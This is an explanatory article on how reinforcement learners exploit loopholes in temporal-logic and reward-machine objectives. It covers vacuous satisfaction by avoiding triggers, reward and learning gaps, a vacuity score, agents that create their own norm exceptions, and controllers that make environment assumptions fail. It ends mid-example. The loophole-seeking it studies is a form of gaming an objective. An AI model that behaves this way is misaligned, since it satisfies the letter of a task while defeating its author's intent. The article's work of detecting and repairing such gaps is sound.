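# Recurring loopholes that reinforcement learners exploit in temporal-logic and reward-machine objectives

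## How a logical formula becomes a learner's objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that a programmer attaches to events, such as plus one for reaching a goal. Many researchers now instead write a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens over time, and let software derive the reward from it. LTL came from system verification, where engineers use it to state what a correct system must always or eventually do. Other researchers draw a reward machine, a diagram of states and arrows with a reward on each arrow. A loophole in either kind of objective is behaviour that scores well but is not what the author wanted.

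### Why researchers turned to formulas

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, proposed temporal logic as a way to address reward hacking, in which a learner exploits an imperfect reward. In their example, taken from earlier work, an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for every mess it cleans up may learn to make a mess first and then clean it up.

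Tuning the numbers does not always fix such cases. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which no penalty works. An agent should reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. Action 1 passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal, so it always fails. Action 2 reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it enters another bad state and stays there forever. For any p below 1, action 2 is the right choice.

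Suppose the goal gives a reward of +1, each step in a bad state gives a penalty of r, and each step of delay multiplies rewards and penalties by 0.8. An agent stuck forever in a bad state then accumulates a total penalty of (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …)r = 5r. Action 2 therefore has an average penalty of 5pr, while action 1 always has a penalty of r. With p = 0.1, action 2's average penalty is 0.5r, and it has the higher expected return for any r above 0.16. With p = 0.3, its average penalty is 1.5r, so increasing r only makes action 2 look worse than action 1. The formula for the task, "no bad state until the goal", ranks action 2 first in both environments.

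Logic also had practical advantages. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out that a requirement on the whole course of behaviour, such as visiting targets in a given order, is more natural to write in logic than as step-by-step rewards. An engineer can also check a finished policy against the formula independently of its training.

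### From an instruction to a formula

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) introduces its method with a grid that contains a coffee machine, an office and some fragile decorations, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same grid. A delivery robot must fetch a coffee and then go to the office.

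The robot's surroundings form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. The grid of Parac and colleagues measures 12 by 9, which gives 108 states, and the actions are the four moves. Every move succeeds in their version, but on a wet floor, "right" might succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave the robot where it was. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "in cell (4, 6), always go left".

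Formulas contain propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, rather than coordinates. A labelling function maps coordinates to the propositions true there. The *label* of a step is the set of propositions true at that step. For example, the label is {coffee} when the robot arrives at the coffee machine at cell (3, 6), {office} at cell (4, 4), and the empty set {} on bare floor. The *trace* of a run is its sequence of labels, such as {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The rest of the pipeline uses only this trace, so a faulty sensor's report of "coffee" beside an empty machine counts the same as real coffee. Parac and colleagues stress that real event detectors are rarely perfect.

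LTL builds formulas from propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then), plus four operators for time.

| Operator | Meaning | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds now or at some later step | F office: the robot reaches the office sooner or later |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬decoration: the robot never steps on a decoration |
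| X φ ("next") | φ holds at the next step | X coffee: one step from now the robot is at the coffee machine |
| ψ U φ ("until") | φ holds at some step, and ψ holds at every step before it | ¬office U coffee: the robot stays out of the office until it has been to the coffee machine, and it does go there |

The delivery order becomes F(coffee ∧ F office), which means that at some step the robot is at the coffee machine and, at that step or later, it reaches the office. The second F is nested inside the first because F coffee ∧ F office would also hold if the robot went to the office first and got its coffee afterwards.

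In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues give further translations for a video-game world. "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" becomes G(is_night → at_shelter). The formula doesn't need "until daylight" because it applies at every step and requires shelter only at night. A person chose this translation, and the later steps in the pipeline are mechanical, so they would preserve any mistake in it.

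### The automaton and the product

Alur and colleagues describe the usual route from formula to policy in four steps. Software translates the formula into an automaton, runs the automaton alongside the environment, attaches rewards to the combined system, and passes the result to a standard learning algorithm.

An automaton is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as labels arrive. Three states are enough for F(coffee ∧ F office): "start", "has coffee" and "done". The label {coffee} moves the automaton from "start" to "has coffee", {office} moves it from "has coffee" to "done", and any other label leaves the state unchanged. Camacho and colleagues turn such an automaton into a *reward machine* by adding a reward to each transition. Here the move into "done" earns a reward of 1 and every other transition earns 0.

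Parac and colleagues work through a four-move run, which goes through this machine as follows.

| Move | Cell reached | Label | State of the machine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (initial position) | (4, 6) | {} | start | – |
| left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | start → has coffee | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | {} | has coffee | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | {} | has coffee | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | {office} | has coffee → done | 1 |

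Had the robot walked straight down to the office, the last label would have been the same and the reward would have been 0, since the machine would still have been in "start". The reward depends on history, and an ordinary reward on grid cells cannot express that. (Toro Icarte and colleagues' own machine has one more rule: a step onto a decoration ends the run with no reward.)

The *product* removes the difficulty by making the machine's state part of the robot's state. Each state of the product is a pair, such as ⟨cell (4, 6), has coffee⟩, so the 108 cells and three machine states make 324 pairs. When the robot moves from cell s to cell s′, the cell changes according to the environment's probabilities, and the machine's state changes deterministically according to the label and the machine's rules. The reward depends only on the current pair and the move. Toro Icarte and colleagues note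 that any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task. The only difference is that the learner can now take the machine's state into account. In cell (4, 6), for example, the robot should go left without coffee and down with it.

Building the product does not require knowing the environment's probabilities. After each step by the real robot or simulator, the software reads the label and updates the machine, so the construction suits a learner that starts with no knowledge of the environment.

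### From reward to learned policy

The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the run in the table has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, because the reward arrives on the fourth move. A robot that wanders for ten extra moves before delivering gets 0.9¹³, about 0.25.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of the future return for each action at each pair. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate at the new pair. The first successful delivery raises the estimate for the last move. Over later runs, the increase spreads back to earlier moves step by step, until "left" has the highest estimate at ⟨(4, 6), start⟩ and "down" has the highest at ⟨(4, 6), has coffee⟩. The learned policy picks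 the action with the highest estimate at each pair.

The formula gives a second measure of a policy, its *satisfaction probability*, which is the chance that a run under the policy satisfies the formula. If the robot must pass a staircase and falls down it one time in ten before delivering, F(coffee ∧ F office) has a satisfaction probability of 0.9. On a safe floor, the direct robot and the wandering robot both have a satisfaction probability of 1, even though one's return is almost three times the other's. This difference between the measures is harmless here because the policy with the higher return also satisfies the formula. It is more serious in tasks that never end.

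### Acceptance looks at the whole future, a return adds up steps

Suppose the robot must keep delivering coffee to the office indefinitely. The formula is G F(coffee ∧ X F office), which means that at every point in time, the robot will later pick up coffee again and then reach the office. No finite sequence of events completes this task, so the automaton no longer has a "done" state. Instead, it cycles through "no coffee", "carrying" and "delivered", with "delivered" marked as accepting. Under *Büchi acceptance*, an automaton accepts an infinite run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. A robot therefore satisfies the formula if it delivers one cup a week forever, but not if it delivers ten thousand cups and then stops.

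How much a finite piece of a run can settle depends on the formula, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, lay out. Two steps decide coffee ∧ X coffee either way. A finite run can prove F office but never refute it, since the robot might still arrive. For G ¬decoration it is the reverse: one broken vase refutes the formula, and no stretch of careful driving proves it. The endless coffee round is worse than both, because no finite run proves or refutes it. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, draw the consequence for learning: what the agent has seen so far is only ever evidence about satisfaction. (A variant called LTLf reads the same formulas over finite traces, with every operator stopping at the last step.)

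A discounted return, by contrast, weights early rewards more heavily than later ones. Suppose every visit to "delivered" gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99. All the rewards after the first thousand steps add at most 0.0043 to a return that could reach 100. But whether the robot delivers infinitely often depends entirely on what it does after those thousand steps, or after any other finite number of steps. The earlier steps affect whether the formula is satisfied only through the situation they leave the robot in.

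Acceptance also does not depend on how frequent the visits are. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare two policies. The first makes an accepting move every ten steps in every run, while the second makes one at every step in half of its runs and none in the other half. The first is better by the formula, since it satisfies the objective with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. But if each accepting move earns one unit of reward, the second averages 0.5 per step and the first only 0.1.

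### Three gaps

A formula does remove ambiguity about what is being scored. In any environment, every infinite trace either satisfies it or does not, and nobody has to assign relative weights to a broken vase and a late coffee. Given a model of the environment, software can also compute the probability that a learned policy satisfies the formula. Hahn and colleagues confirmed their learned results this way, using a model checker with full access to the MDP.

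The early evidence for logical rewards does little to show whether the formula itself was right. Li and colleagues found that their logic-based rewards produced better policies than hand-made ones on simulated robot-arm tasks. They compared the policies by robustness, which measures how far a trajectory is from violating the formula and was also the reward that the logic-trained policies had maximised. The result supports logic as a way of getting a formula satisfied, but it could not have revealed whether the formula captured what its author wanted.

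Between the author's wish and the robot's behaviour there are three joints, and a loophole can sit in any of them.

The **intent gap** is the difference between what the author wanted and what the formula requires. In the delivery task, "office" is true whenever the robot stands on the office cell, so a robot that carries the cup in and straight out again satisfies F(coffee ∧ F office) with probability 1. A well-known version of this gap is vacuous satisfaction, in which a formula with an "if" part is satisfied because the "if" part never comes true. Improving the reward or the learning algorithm does not close the gap, because a better learner will satisfy the wrong formula more reliably. The author has to change the formula or the propositions, for example by adding a proposition for "cup on desk".

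A **reward gap** exists when the policy that maximises the return does not maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose a robot earns one unit of reward per delivery. A safe corridor allows a delivery every ten steps forever, while a shortcut allows one every two steps but carries a 40% risk of a fatal fall on the first crossing. The robot may prefer the shortcut because it pays 0.3 per step on average, compared with 0.1 for the corridor. Careful tuning cannot rule this out in general. Alur and colleagues proved that even for "eventually b" there are settings in which no discounted reward machine, fixed before the transition probabilities are known, makes the right policy optimal for all possible probabilities. The formula can stay the same, since the fix belongs in the reward or in how the learner adds it up. For example, Voloshin and colleagues stop discounting the time between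 visits to accepting states.

The **learning gap** is the difference between the objective and the policy that training produces. The reward agrees with the formula, but the learned policy falls short because of ties or limited experience. In an example adapted from Yang and colleagues, a robot faces a jammed door with two unmarked buttons. One opens the door to the office and the other locks it permanently, but each press has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. After 1,000 presses, the chance that the robot has seen either button do anything is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Otherwise it has to guess, and a wrong guess reduces the probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to 0. Ties do similar damage because, if delivering now and delivering later have the same value, the robot's estimates give it no reason ever to deliver now.

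Yang and colleagues proved that the problem in the door example is general. For every formula that a fixed number of steps cannot decide, which includes nearly everything one would want to express with F or G, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after an amount of experience set in advance, unless it is given extra knowledge about the environment. Such guarantees do exist for discounted rewards, because discounting gives little weight to the distant future, which is also what causes the reward gap. An office that takes 10,000 presses to reach adds almost nothing to a discounted return, so a wrong guess about the buttons barely lowers the return. Littman and colleagues openly accepted that trade-off in their geometric LTL, where each operator expires with a small fixed probability at every step. This makes the task learnable but also changes it slightly.

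An engineer who has a model of the environment can often tell which gap caused a policy to misbehave by computing the policy's return and satisfaction probability and comparing each with the best achievable value. If both are at their maximum, the fault is in the formula. If the return is maximal but the satisfaction probability is poor, that suggests a fault in the reward. If both fall short, training is the first thing to check, although the reward or the formula may also have a fault that isn't visible because the policy never got good at its objective.

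## Satisfying an implication by avoiding its trigger

Vacuous satisfaction is an easy intent gap to create because many requirements have the form "if this happens, do that". A learner can satisfy such a requirement by avoiding every situation in which the "if" part, the trigger, is true, so it never has to do what the "then" part requires.

### Two routes with the same score

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives a small worked case on FrozenLake, a standard test grid in which an agent crosses a frozen lake from a start cell to a goal cell and must not fall into a hole. One further cell has the label "act" and another has the label "reset". The formula is

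F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The agent must reach the goal and never enter a hole. If it visits "act", it must also visit "reset" at that step or later. Visiting "act" is like opening a valve, and visiting "reset" is like closing it. Two routes of eight moves lead safely to the goal, and only one of them crosses the "act" cell.

| Clause | Route through "act" | Route around "act" |
|---|---|---|
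| F goal | True: the agent arrives on move 8 | True: the agent arrives on move 8 |
| G ¬hole | True: no hole on the route | True: no hole on the route |
| G(act → F reset) | True: the agent visits "act" and later "reset" | True: "act" is false at every step, so the implication holds at every step |

Both routes have a satisfaction probability of 1 and the same task return, so an evaluation that reports only those two numbers does not show which route the learner took. The objective favors neither route, so the one it learns depends on chance during training.

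Now suppose the valve sticks, so that the reset fails 5% of the time. The route through "act" satisfies the formula with probability 0.95, while the route around it still does so with probability 1. The *sparse acceptance reward*, a common choice, is 1 at the end of a run if the finished trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula, so maximising it means avoiding "act".

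The preference for avoidance doesn't depend on the 5%. If a policy triggers the duty with probability q and then discharges it with probability p, its satisfaction probability is 1 − q(1 − p). For any p below 1, this is highest at q = 0, so avoidance is still slightly better when the reset works 99.9% of the time.

Retries reduce the advantage of avoiding the trigger. F reset sets no deadline, so an agent with time for a second independent attempt fails only 0.25% of the time, and an agent with unlimited attempts almost never fails. But most training episodes end after a fixed number of steps, so some advantage usually remains.

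### How model checkers detect vacuity

Engineers who verify hardware ran into the same problem in the 1990s. They use model checkers, which test whether every possible run of a system model satisfies a formula. A model in which no request ever occurs passes the check for G(request → F grant). *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives one possible cause, a modelling error that makes requests impossible. The check then passes without testing the response.

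Beer and colleagues proposed a test for such cases in 1997. As *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) restates their definition, a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged. Trying every replacement is impossible, and their method covered only a restricted class of formulas. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), Kupferman and Vardi gave a general method for a much larger class that includes LTL. They showed that it is enough to replace each part once, with whichever constant, "true" or "false", makes the formula harder to satisfy, and check again.

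The right constant for the test depends on whether the proposition it replaces is negated. The implication act → F reset is shorthand for ¬act ∨ F reset. Here "reset" is not negated, so the test replaces it with "false", which makes the formula harder to satisfy.

1. Replace "reset" with "false". The clause becomes G(act → F false).
2. F false can never hold, so the clause is equivalent to G(act → false).
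3. An implication whose "then" part is false holds only if its "if" part is false too. The clause is therefore equivalent to G ¬act.

The strengthened formula is F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act. The route around "act" still satisfies it, so "reset" had no effect on whether that route satisfied the original formula. "Reset" did matter on the route through "act", which violates the strengthened formula. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold in a model and would still hold if strengthened.

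The same test gives a different result for "act". Because "act" is under a negation, replacing it with "true" makes the clause harder to satisfy, and the clause becomes G F reset. On a finite trace, this requires "reset" to be true at the last step. Both routes end at the goal instead, so neither satisfies the new clause, which means "act" mattered on both. On the route that avoids "act", the original clause holds only because the trigger never occurs, and the duty to reset plays no part.

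Vacuity checks are fast enough for routine use. *LASA* (2025), which describes a method for having language models write security properties for chips, still includes the test and restates that it takes at most about the time of one ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula. The time can rise sharply if the same part occurs several times in a formula. Kupferman and Vardi's method also looks for an *interesting witness*, which for the request formula is a run that satisfies it and contains a request. An engineer can read such a run to see how the system responds to the request.

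In hardware verification, a missing request is usually an accident, but reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring behaviour, so it will tend to leave out the trigger if that raises the score. A learned policy may also trigger the duty in some runs and not in others, so a yes-or-no verdict on the whole model is too coarse.

### A vacuity score for policies

Bacchiani replaces the verdict with a number. The *vacuity score* of a policy is the share of its successful runs that would also satisfy the strengthened formula:

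V = Pr(the run satisfies the strengthened formula | the run satisfies the original formula).

A vacuity score (V) of 0 means that every successful run needed the reset, and a score of 1 means that none did. Suppose a policy takes the route through "act" in 300 of 1,000 runs, and the reset works in 285 of those. The policy succeeds in 985 runs, and 700 of them never reach "act", so V = 700/985, or about 0.71. The calculation excludes the 15 failed runs because otherwise a policy could lower its score by triggering the duty and then failing to perform it. A policy that never satisfies the formula has no score.

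A policy can have a high vacuity score because the environment leaves it no alternative, for example if a wall surrounds the "act" cell. Bacchiani therefore computes an *environmental floor*, the lowest vacuity score available to any policy whose satisfaction probability is at least some threshold η. The policy's score minus the floor is the vacuity that the environment did not force. On small problems, software can compute the floor exactly by listing all plans of action or by solving a series of linear programs over the product.

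On the FrozenLake map with a reliable reset, the floor is 0 because the route through "act" always succeeds. A policy that goes around "act" scores 1, so all of its vacuity is avoidable. If a wall blocked access to "act", the same policy would still score 1, but the floor would also be 1, so none of its vacuity would be avoidable.

The floor depends heavily on η once the reset can fail. With a 5% failure rate and η = 1, only policies that avoid "act" qualify, so the floor jumps to 1 and the avoidance counts as forced. With η = 0.95, the route through "act" qualifies again and the floor returns to 0. At η = 0.98, a policy may take that route in at most 40% of its runs, which gives a floor of 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. A reviewer who sets η at the best achievable satisfaction probability will therefore excuse avoidance exactly when the learner has an incentive to avoid. Reporting the floor for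 several values of η would be safer.

### What the trained policies did

Bacchiani trained agents with tabular Q-learning, using fixed-length episodes and no discounting. Each agent learned from one of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula; the sparse acceptance reward; or the sparse reward plus *distance shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards based on how far the trace still is from acceptance. The main experiments used 50 independent training runs for each reward. The problems were small enough to compute the optimal values exactly, and training stopped once the learned values matched them or the largest episode budget ran out.

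To compare rewards fairly, Bacchiani matched each FrozenLake policy with others of nearly equal satisfaction probability and task return, then subtracted their average vacuity score from that policy's score. Under the sparse acceptance reward, the difference averaged +0.237 (95% confidence interval 0.145 to 0.325) and was positive in 44 of 50 seeds. It averaged −0.165 under distance shaping (95% confidence interval −0.270 to −0.060) and −0.073 under the task reward, where the interval included zero.

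These figures are relative, so a negative one could easily be mistaken for evidence that shaping prevents avoidance. Converting them back to counts helps avoid this mistake. On a grid with no randomness, a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation visits "act" in every run or in none, so its score is 0 or 1, and a positive excess means that it avoided the trigger. The three averages almost exactly match 44 of 50 policies avoiding "act" under the sparse reward, 28 of 49 under the task reward (one seed had no score) and 24 of 50 under shaping. The last two counts are reconstructed from the averages, and Bacchiani does not report them. If they are right, about half the policies avoided the trigger even when the reward did not depend on the formula, and the sparse reward raised that share to nearly nine in ten, while shaping left it at about half.

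The sparse and the shaped reward have the same optimal policies, so the difference between them must come from how learning chooses among those policies. A plausible explanation is that early in training, the agent's value estimates are lower for moves towards "act", because an agent that wanders onto "act" and then reaches the goal without a reset gets nothing from the sparse reward, while one that misses "act" gets the full amount. Once the agent has learned a route with the maximum reward, it gains nothing by switching.

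Bacchiani repeated the FrozenLake experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with different learning rates and exploration schedules, and with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. These checks make it less likely that the result is an artefact of one setting, but they still cover only one formula on one small map.

Results in the other environments are more mixed. In Taxi, an agent picks up and delivers a passenger, and Bacchiani added a rule that a maintenance warning must lead to a visit to a maintenance location. Bacchiani trained policies with only five seeds per reward, and all fifteen avoided the warning, so none made the visit that the rule was meant to produce. Bacchiani classifies this case as "invariance", a label for clauses whose role the environment fixes. But the criteria for that label also admit cases in which all the learned policies merely behave alike,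 so meeting them does not prove that the environment forced these policies to avoid the warning.

In a version of OfficeWorld, an agent collects coffee and mail in either order and takes them to an office. The formula lists both orders as alternatives. All the policies satisfied it, and each order went unused in about half of the cases, with no reliable difference between the rewards. This vacuity is harmless because the author meant to offer a choice, but the score can't be used to tell it apart from vacuity that arises when the agent skips a required task.

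The opposite happened with a water-tank controller, whose rules require it to stay in its new mode for a while after opening or closing a valve. The tank's dynamics force the controller to keep switching, so the trigger occurs whatever the agent learns. With both formula-based rewards, policies almost always satisfied the formula and had a vacuity score of 0.

In a few other environments, some rewards never produced a policy that reliably satisfied the formula, which is a different kind of failure. All these results come from one preprint, on problems small enough to solve exactly. FrozenLake is the only case where the type of reward changed the amount of avoidance. For agents based on neural networks, Bacchiani suggests estimating the score from sampled runs but did not test this.

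### Why weakening a clause and retraining often proves nothing

To test whether the reset clause influenced training, a reviewer can weaken the clause, train new agents and compare them with the originals. Replacing "reset" with "true" makes the clause trivially true and leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. A difference in the new agents' behavior does not by itself show that the clause caused it.

Bacchiani proves that this conclusion often doesn't follow. Suppose every trace that satisfies the strong formula also satisfies the weak one, and some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1. That policy also satisfies the weak formula with probability 1, so it is optimal for both sparse acceptance rewards, and training on either formula can produce it. Two groups of agents may differ only because they broke ties between optimal policies differently. They may also look the same even though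 the clause ruled out some behaviour, because neither group learned that behaviour.

The theorem covers distance shaping as well. The shaping term assigns a number Φ to each situation and pays the change in Φ at every step. Over a run of H steps the payments add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_H − Φ_{H−1}) = Φ_H − Φ₀.

The starting value Φ₀ does not depend on the policy, and in Bacchiani's version the final value Φ_H depends only on whether the finished trace satisfies the formula. The expected return is therefore c + k × (satisfaction probability), where c and k are constants and k is positive. The same policies maximise this return and the sparse reward.

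In the FrozenLake example with a reliable reset, both routes are optimal under both formulas, so the experiment can show only how training broke the tie. With the 5% failure rate, the route around "act" is still optimal under both formulas, but the route through "act" is optimal only under the weak one. A large shift from mixed routes to avoidance would then be evidence that the clause had influenced training by keeping agents away from the duty.

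Bacchiani also checked how often published specifications allow a clean version of this experiment, using 24 reward-machine tasks and 149 formulas from DeepLTL, a project that trains agents to follow many different LTL instructions. Of the 4,526 clause occurrences that a researcher might alter, 631 (about 14%) passed a screen based on the text of the formula. The most common problem, found in 3,482 cases, was a collision, where changes in two different places produce the same formula. In the reset clause, for example, replacing "reset" with "true" and replacing the whole of "F reset" with "true" both make the clause disappear, so no experiment could tell their effects apart. The theorem applies even to weakenings that pass the screen.

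A better experiment uses two objectives that share no optimal policy. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with a formula that required a visit to "act" and 50 with one that forbade it. All 100 learned their assigned objective, and the cells visited by the two groups differed far more than chance would explain. This confirms that the measurement can detect an influence on training when there is one, but the case is easy because two groups of successful agents could not have behaved alike.

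### When avoidance is what the author wanted

Many triggers are events that nobody wants to happen. Someone who writes G(spill → F clean) hopes that the robot never spills anything. A robot that spilled coffee in order to clean it up would trigger the clause and satisfy it, but it would be behaving like the mess-making office robot in Li and colleagues' example.

Verification engineers have raised a version of this objection. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem. Ben-David and colleagues proposed a narrower test for triggers that never occur, and in their experience a positive result always indicated a fault in the model, the environment or the formula. A chip designer who writes a rule about requests expects requests, so a model without any is probably wrong. This reasoning does not carry over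 to learned policies, because a policy that never triggers a rule about spills may simply be good at avoiding them.

Whether avoiding the trigger is a loophole depends on whether the author wants the trigger to occur, which the formula doesn't specify. G(spill → F clean) and G(request → F grant) have the same structure, but the author presumably wants requests and not spills. A robot that stays out of earshot so that nobody can ask it for coffee satisfies the second formula perfectly but is useless. The vacuity score can show that a policy never performed a duty, but a person has to decide whether that is a problem.

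Avoidance is harder to defend when it gives the agent something the rule's author meant to forbid. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies this as *norm avoidance*. In one example, taken from earlier work, a version of Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. As an implication, the rule is "if no orange ghost is near, do not eat a ghost". Eating ghosts also earns extra reward, so the agent has an incentive to make the trigger false by walking up to an orange ghost, and then eat it.

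Alcaraz mainly asks whether the agent brought about the exception itself. If something else has blocked the road and there is no other route, a self-driving car may use the pavement. An agent that creates its own exception needs a legitimate reason, such as another goal it could not otherwise reach. The thesis defines an agent as responsible for an exception if it took an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. Under this definition, the FrozenLake agent that walks around "act" has avoided no norm, since it never goes on to do anything the suspended rule would have prohibited.

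When two policies are otherwise equal, Bacchiani recommends that engineers prefer the one that exercises the clause, or retrain towards it. This is sensible when the trigger is a request, but not when it is a spill. Bacchiani also recommends adding tests that force the trigger, which is useful in both cases. A customer may knock over a cup, and a robot that never encountered a spill in training has had no chance to learn to clean one up.

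### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct repair is to require the trigger:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ F act ∧ G(act → F reset).

The route around "act" now violates the formula. Bacchiani's agents learned to visit "act" in all 50 seeds when their formula required it, so such a requirement can work, at least on a small grid. But with the unreliable reset, the highest achievable satisfaction probability falls from 1 to 0.95, and the agent has to take a risk it could have avoided. That may be acceptable when the trigger is opening a valve that someone needs to open, but it would be absurd when the trigger is a spill. The new clause also requires only one visit, so an agent that opens the valve once, closes it and never touches it again has met the requirement.

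Requiring the trigger works badly when the agent doesn't control it. If customers make requests in only 60% of runs, adding F request limits the satisfaction probability to 0.6, however well the agent serves them. With a sparse reward, the agent gets nothing in the other 40% of runs. Authors sometimes state such outside events as assumptions about the environment, but this creates a further loophole, in which the agent forces the environment to break the assumption. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives an example.

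A second repair keeps the formula unchanged but forces the trigger in some episodes. A simulator can start the agent on the "act" cell or issue a request at a random moment. Suppose a fifth of the training episodes begin on "act". In those episodes only a reset can satisfy the formula, so the agent has an incentive to learn to reset. It can still avoid the trigger in the rest. With the 5% failure rate, the highest achievable average satisfaction rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99.

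Forced episodes help when something pushes the agent onto "act" in real use. If that happens in 2% of runs, an agent that never learned to reset satisfies the formula in only the other 98%, plus any runs where it resets by luck. An agent that learned to reset in forced episodes reaches 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.95, or 99.9%. Forced episodes suit both spills and requests, because the agent learns the required response without being rewarded for seeking out the trigger.

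Forced scenarios require control over the environment, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous with a real valve. The staged trigger also has to resemble the real one, since a spill at the start of an episode may be much easier to deal with than one in the middle of a delivery. When forced scenarios are used as a test, an engineer needs 59 forced runs in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a reset fails less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Even a perfect result would not show whether the agent will serve requests or avoid them in unforced runs, so the engineer should also measure how often the trigger occurs in those runs.

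Alcaraz addresses self-made exceptions by changing the agent's order of priorities. The agent first minimises outright violations, then cases in which it acts against a norm after disabling that norm itself, and only then maximises reward. Because the order is strict, no amount of reward from eating ghosts can compensate for a self-made exception. The simplest version doesn't need labelled goal states, but it cannot handle cases where a second, fully compliant route to the goal exists. A fuller version can, if someone labels the goal states. Both versions need extra value estimates for each norm, and the benchmark cases are small and deterministic.

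Designers can borrow a check from program verification to use before any training. A verifier that compares a program with its specification will accept the specification "ensures true", which every program satisfies. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to write better specifications by rewarding them for rejecting wrong outputs. For a function that should return the largest number in a list, a good specification has to reject 100 as the answer for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. Someone writing a temporal formula could likewise list a few traces that should count as failures, such as a day on which the robot hides from every customer, and check that the formula rejects them. This takes minutes and needs no simulator, but it can only catch loopholes that the designer has already thought of.

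## Making the environment break its assumptions

Some specifications have the form "assumptions → guarantees", meaning that the system must deliver certain results if the environment behaves in certain ways. An agent that makes the assumptions false no longer has to achieve anything, whereas the FrozenLake agent that walks around "act" escapes only one duty.

Authors add assumptions because few tasks are possible in an environment that does its worst. Suppose a robot must keep delivering coffee through a door. If the door may stay shut forever, no controller can promise a delivery, so the author assumes that the door opens infinitely often:

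G F open → G F delivered.

The door swings out into the corridor and cannot open while the robot stands in front of it. A sensible robot waits in a bay to one side, drives through when the door opens and returns by another route. But a robot that parks in front of the door forever also satisfies the formula. Because the door never opens, the left side of the implication is false, so the implication is true even though no coffee arrives.

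*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives an even smaller example. Let φ be the task and "out" a signal that the system itself controls. With the assumption F out, the specification becomes F out → φ, which is equivalent to G ¬out ∨ φ. The system can satisfy it by never raising the signal. The paper therefore requires that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption.

### The GR(1) fragment

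Most of the evidence on this loophole comes from *reactive synthesis*, in which software constructs a controller directly from a formula instead of training one. The software treats the task as a game in which, at each step, the environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor readings, and the controller chooses the outputs, such as motor commands. A specification is *realizable* if some controller satisfies it no matter what the environment chooses.

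For full LTL, the time needed to solve this game can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted form called GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1. As Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, describe it, an author may write three kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What it restricts | Example |
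|---|---|---|
| Initial | The starting situation | The robot starts without cargo |
| Safety | What may hold at each step or change by the next one | While the robot stands still, its station sensor does not change |
| Justice | What must happen infinitely often | The robot drops off cargo |

Whoever writes a GR(1) specification marks every constraint as an assumption about the environment or a guarantee by the system. GR(1) can't express everything that LTL can, but generating a controller from it is fast. Maoz and Ringert generated a forklift controller with 3,412 states in about two seconds on a laptop.

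In slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, a controller that makes the environment break a justice assumption is released only from its own justice guarantees. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the controller must still obey its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has obeyed its own initial and safety assumptions. A robot parked in front of the door will therefore not run over any vases, so a test that checks only for accidents can easily miss the fault.

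### The forklift that stopped

Maoz and Ringert built a Lego forklift and synthesized its controller from six informal requirements, one of which was to keep delivering cargo. An early version of the specification contained two reasonable assumptions:

- If the forklift is not moving, the reading of its station sensor does not change.
- If the forklift drives forward, it will eventually leave the station.

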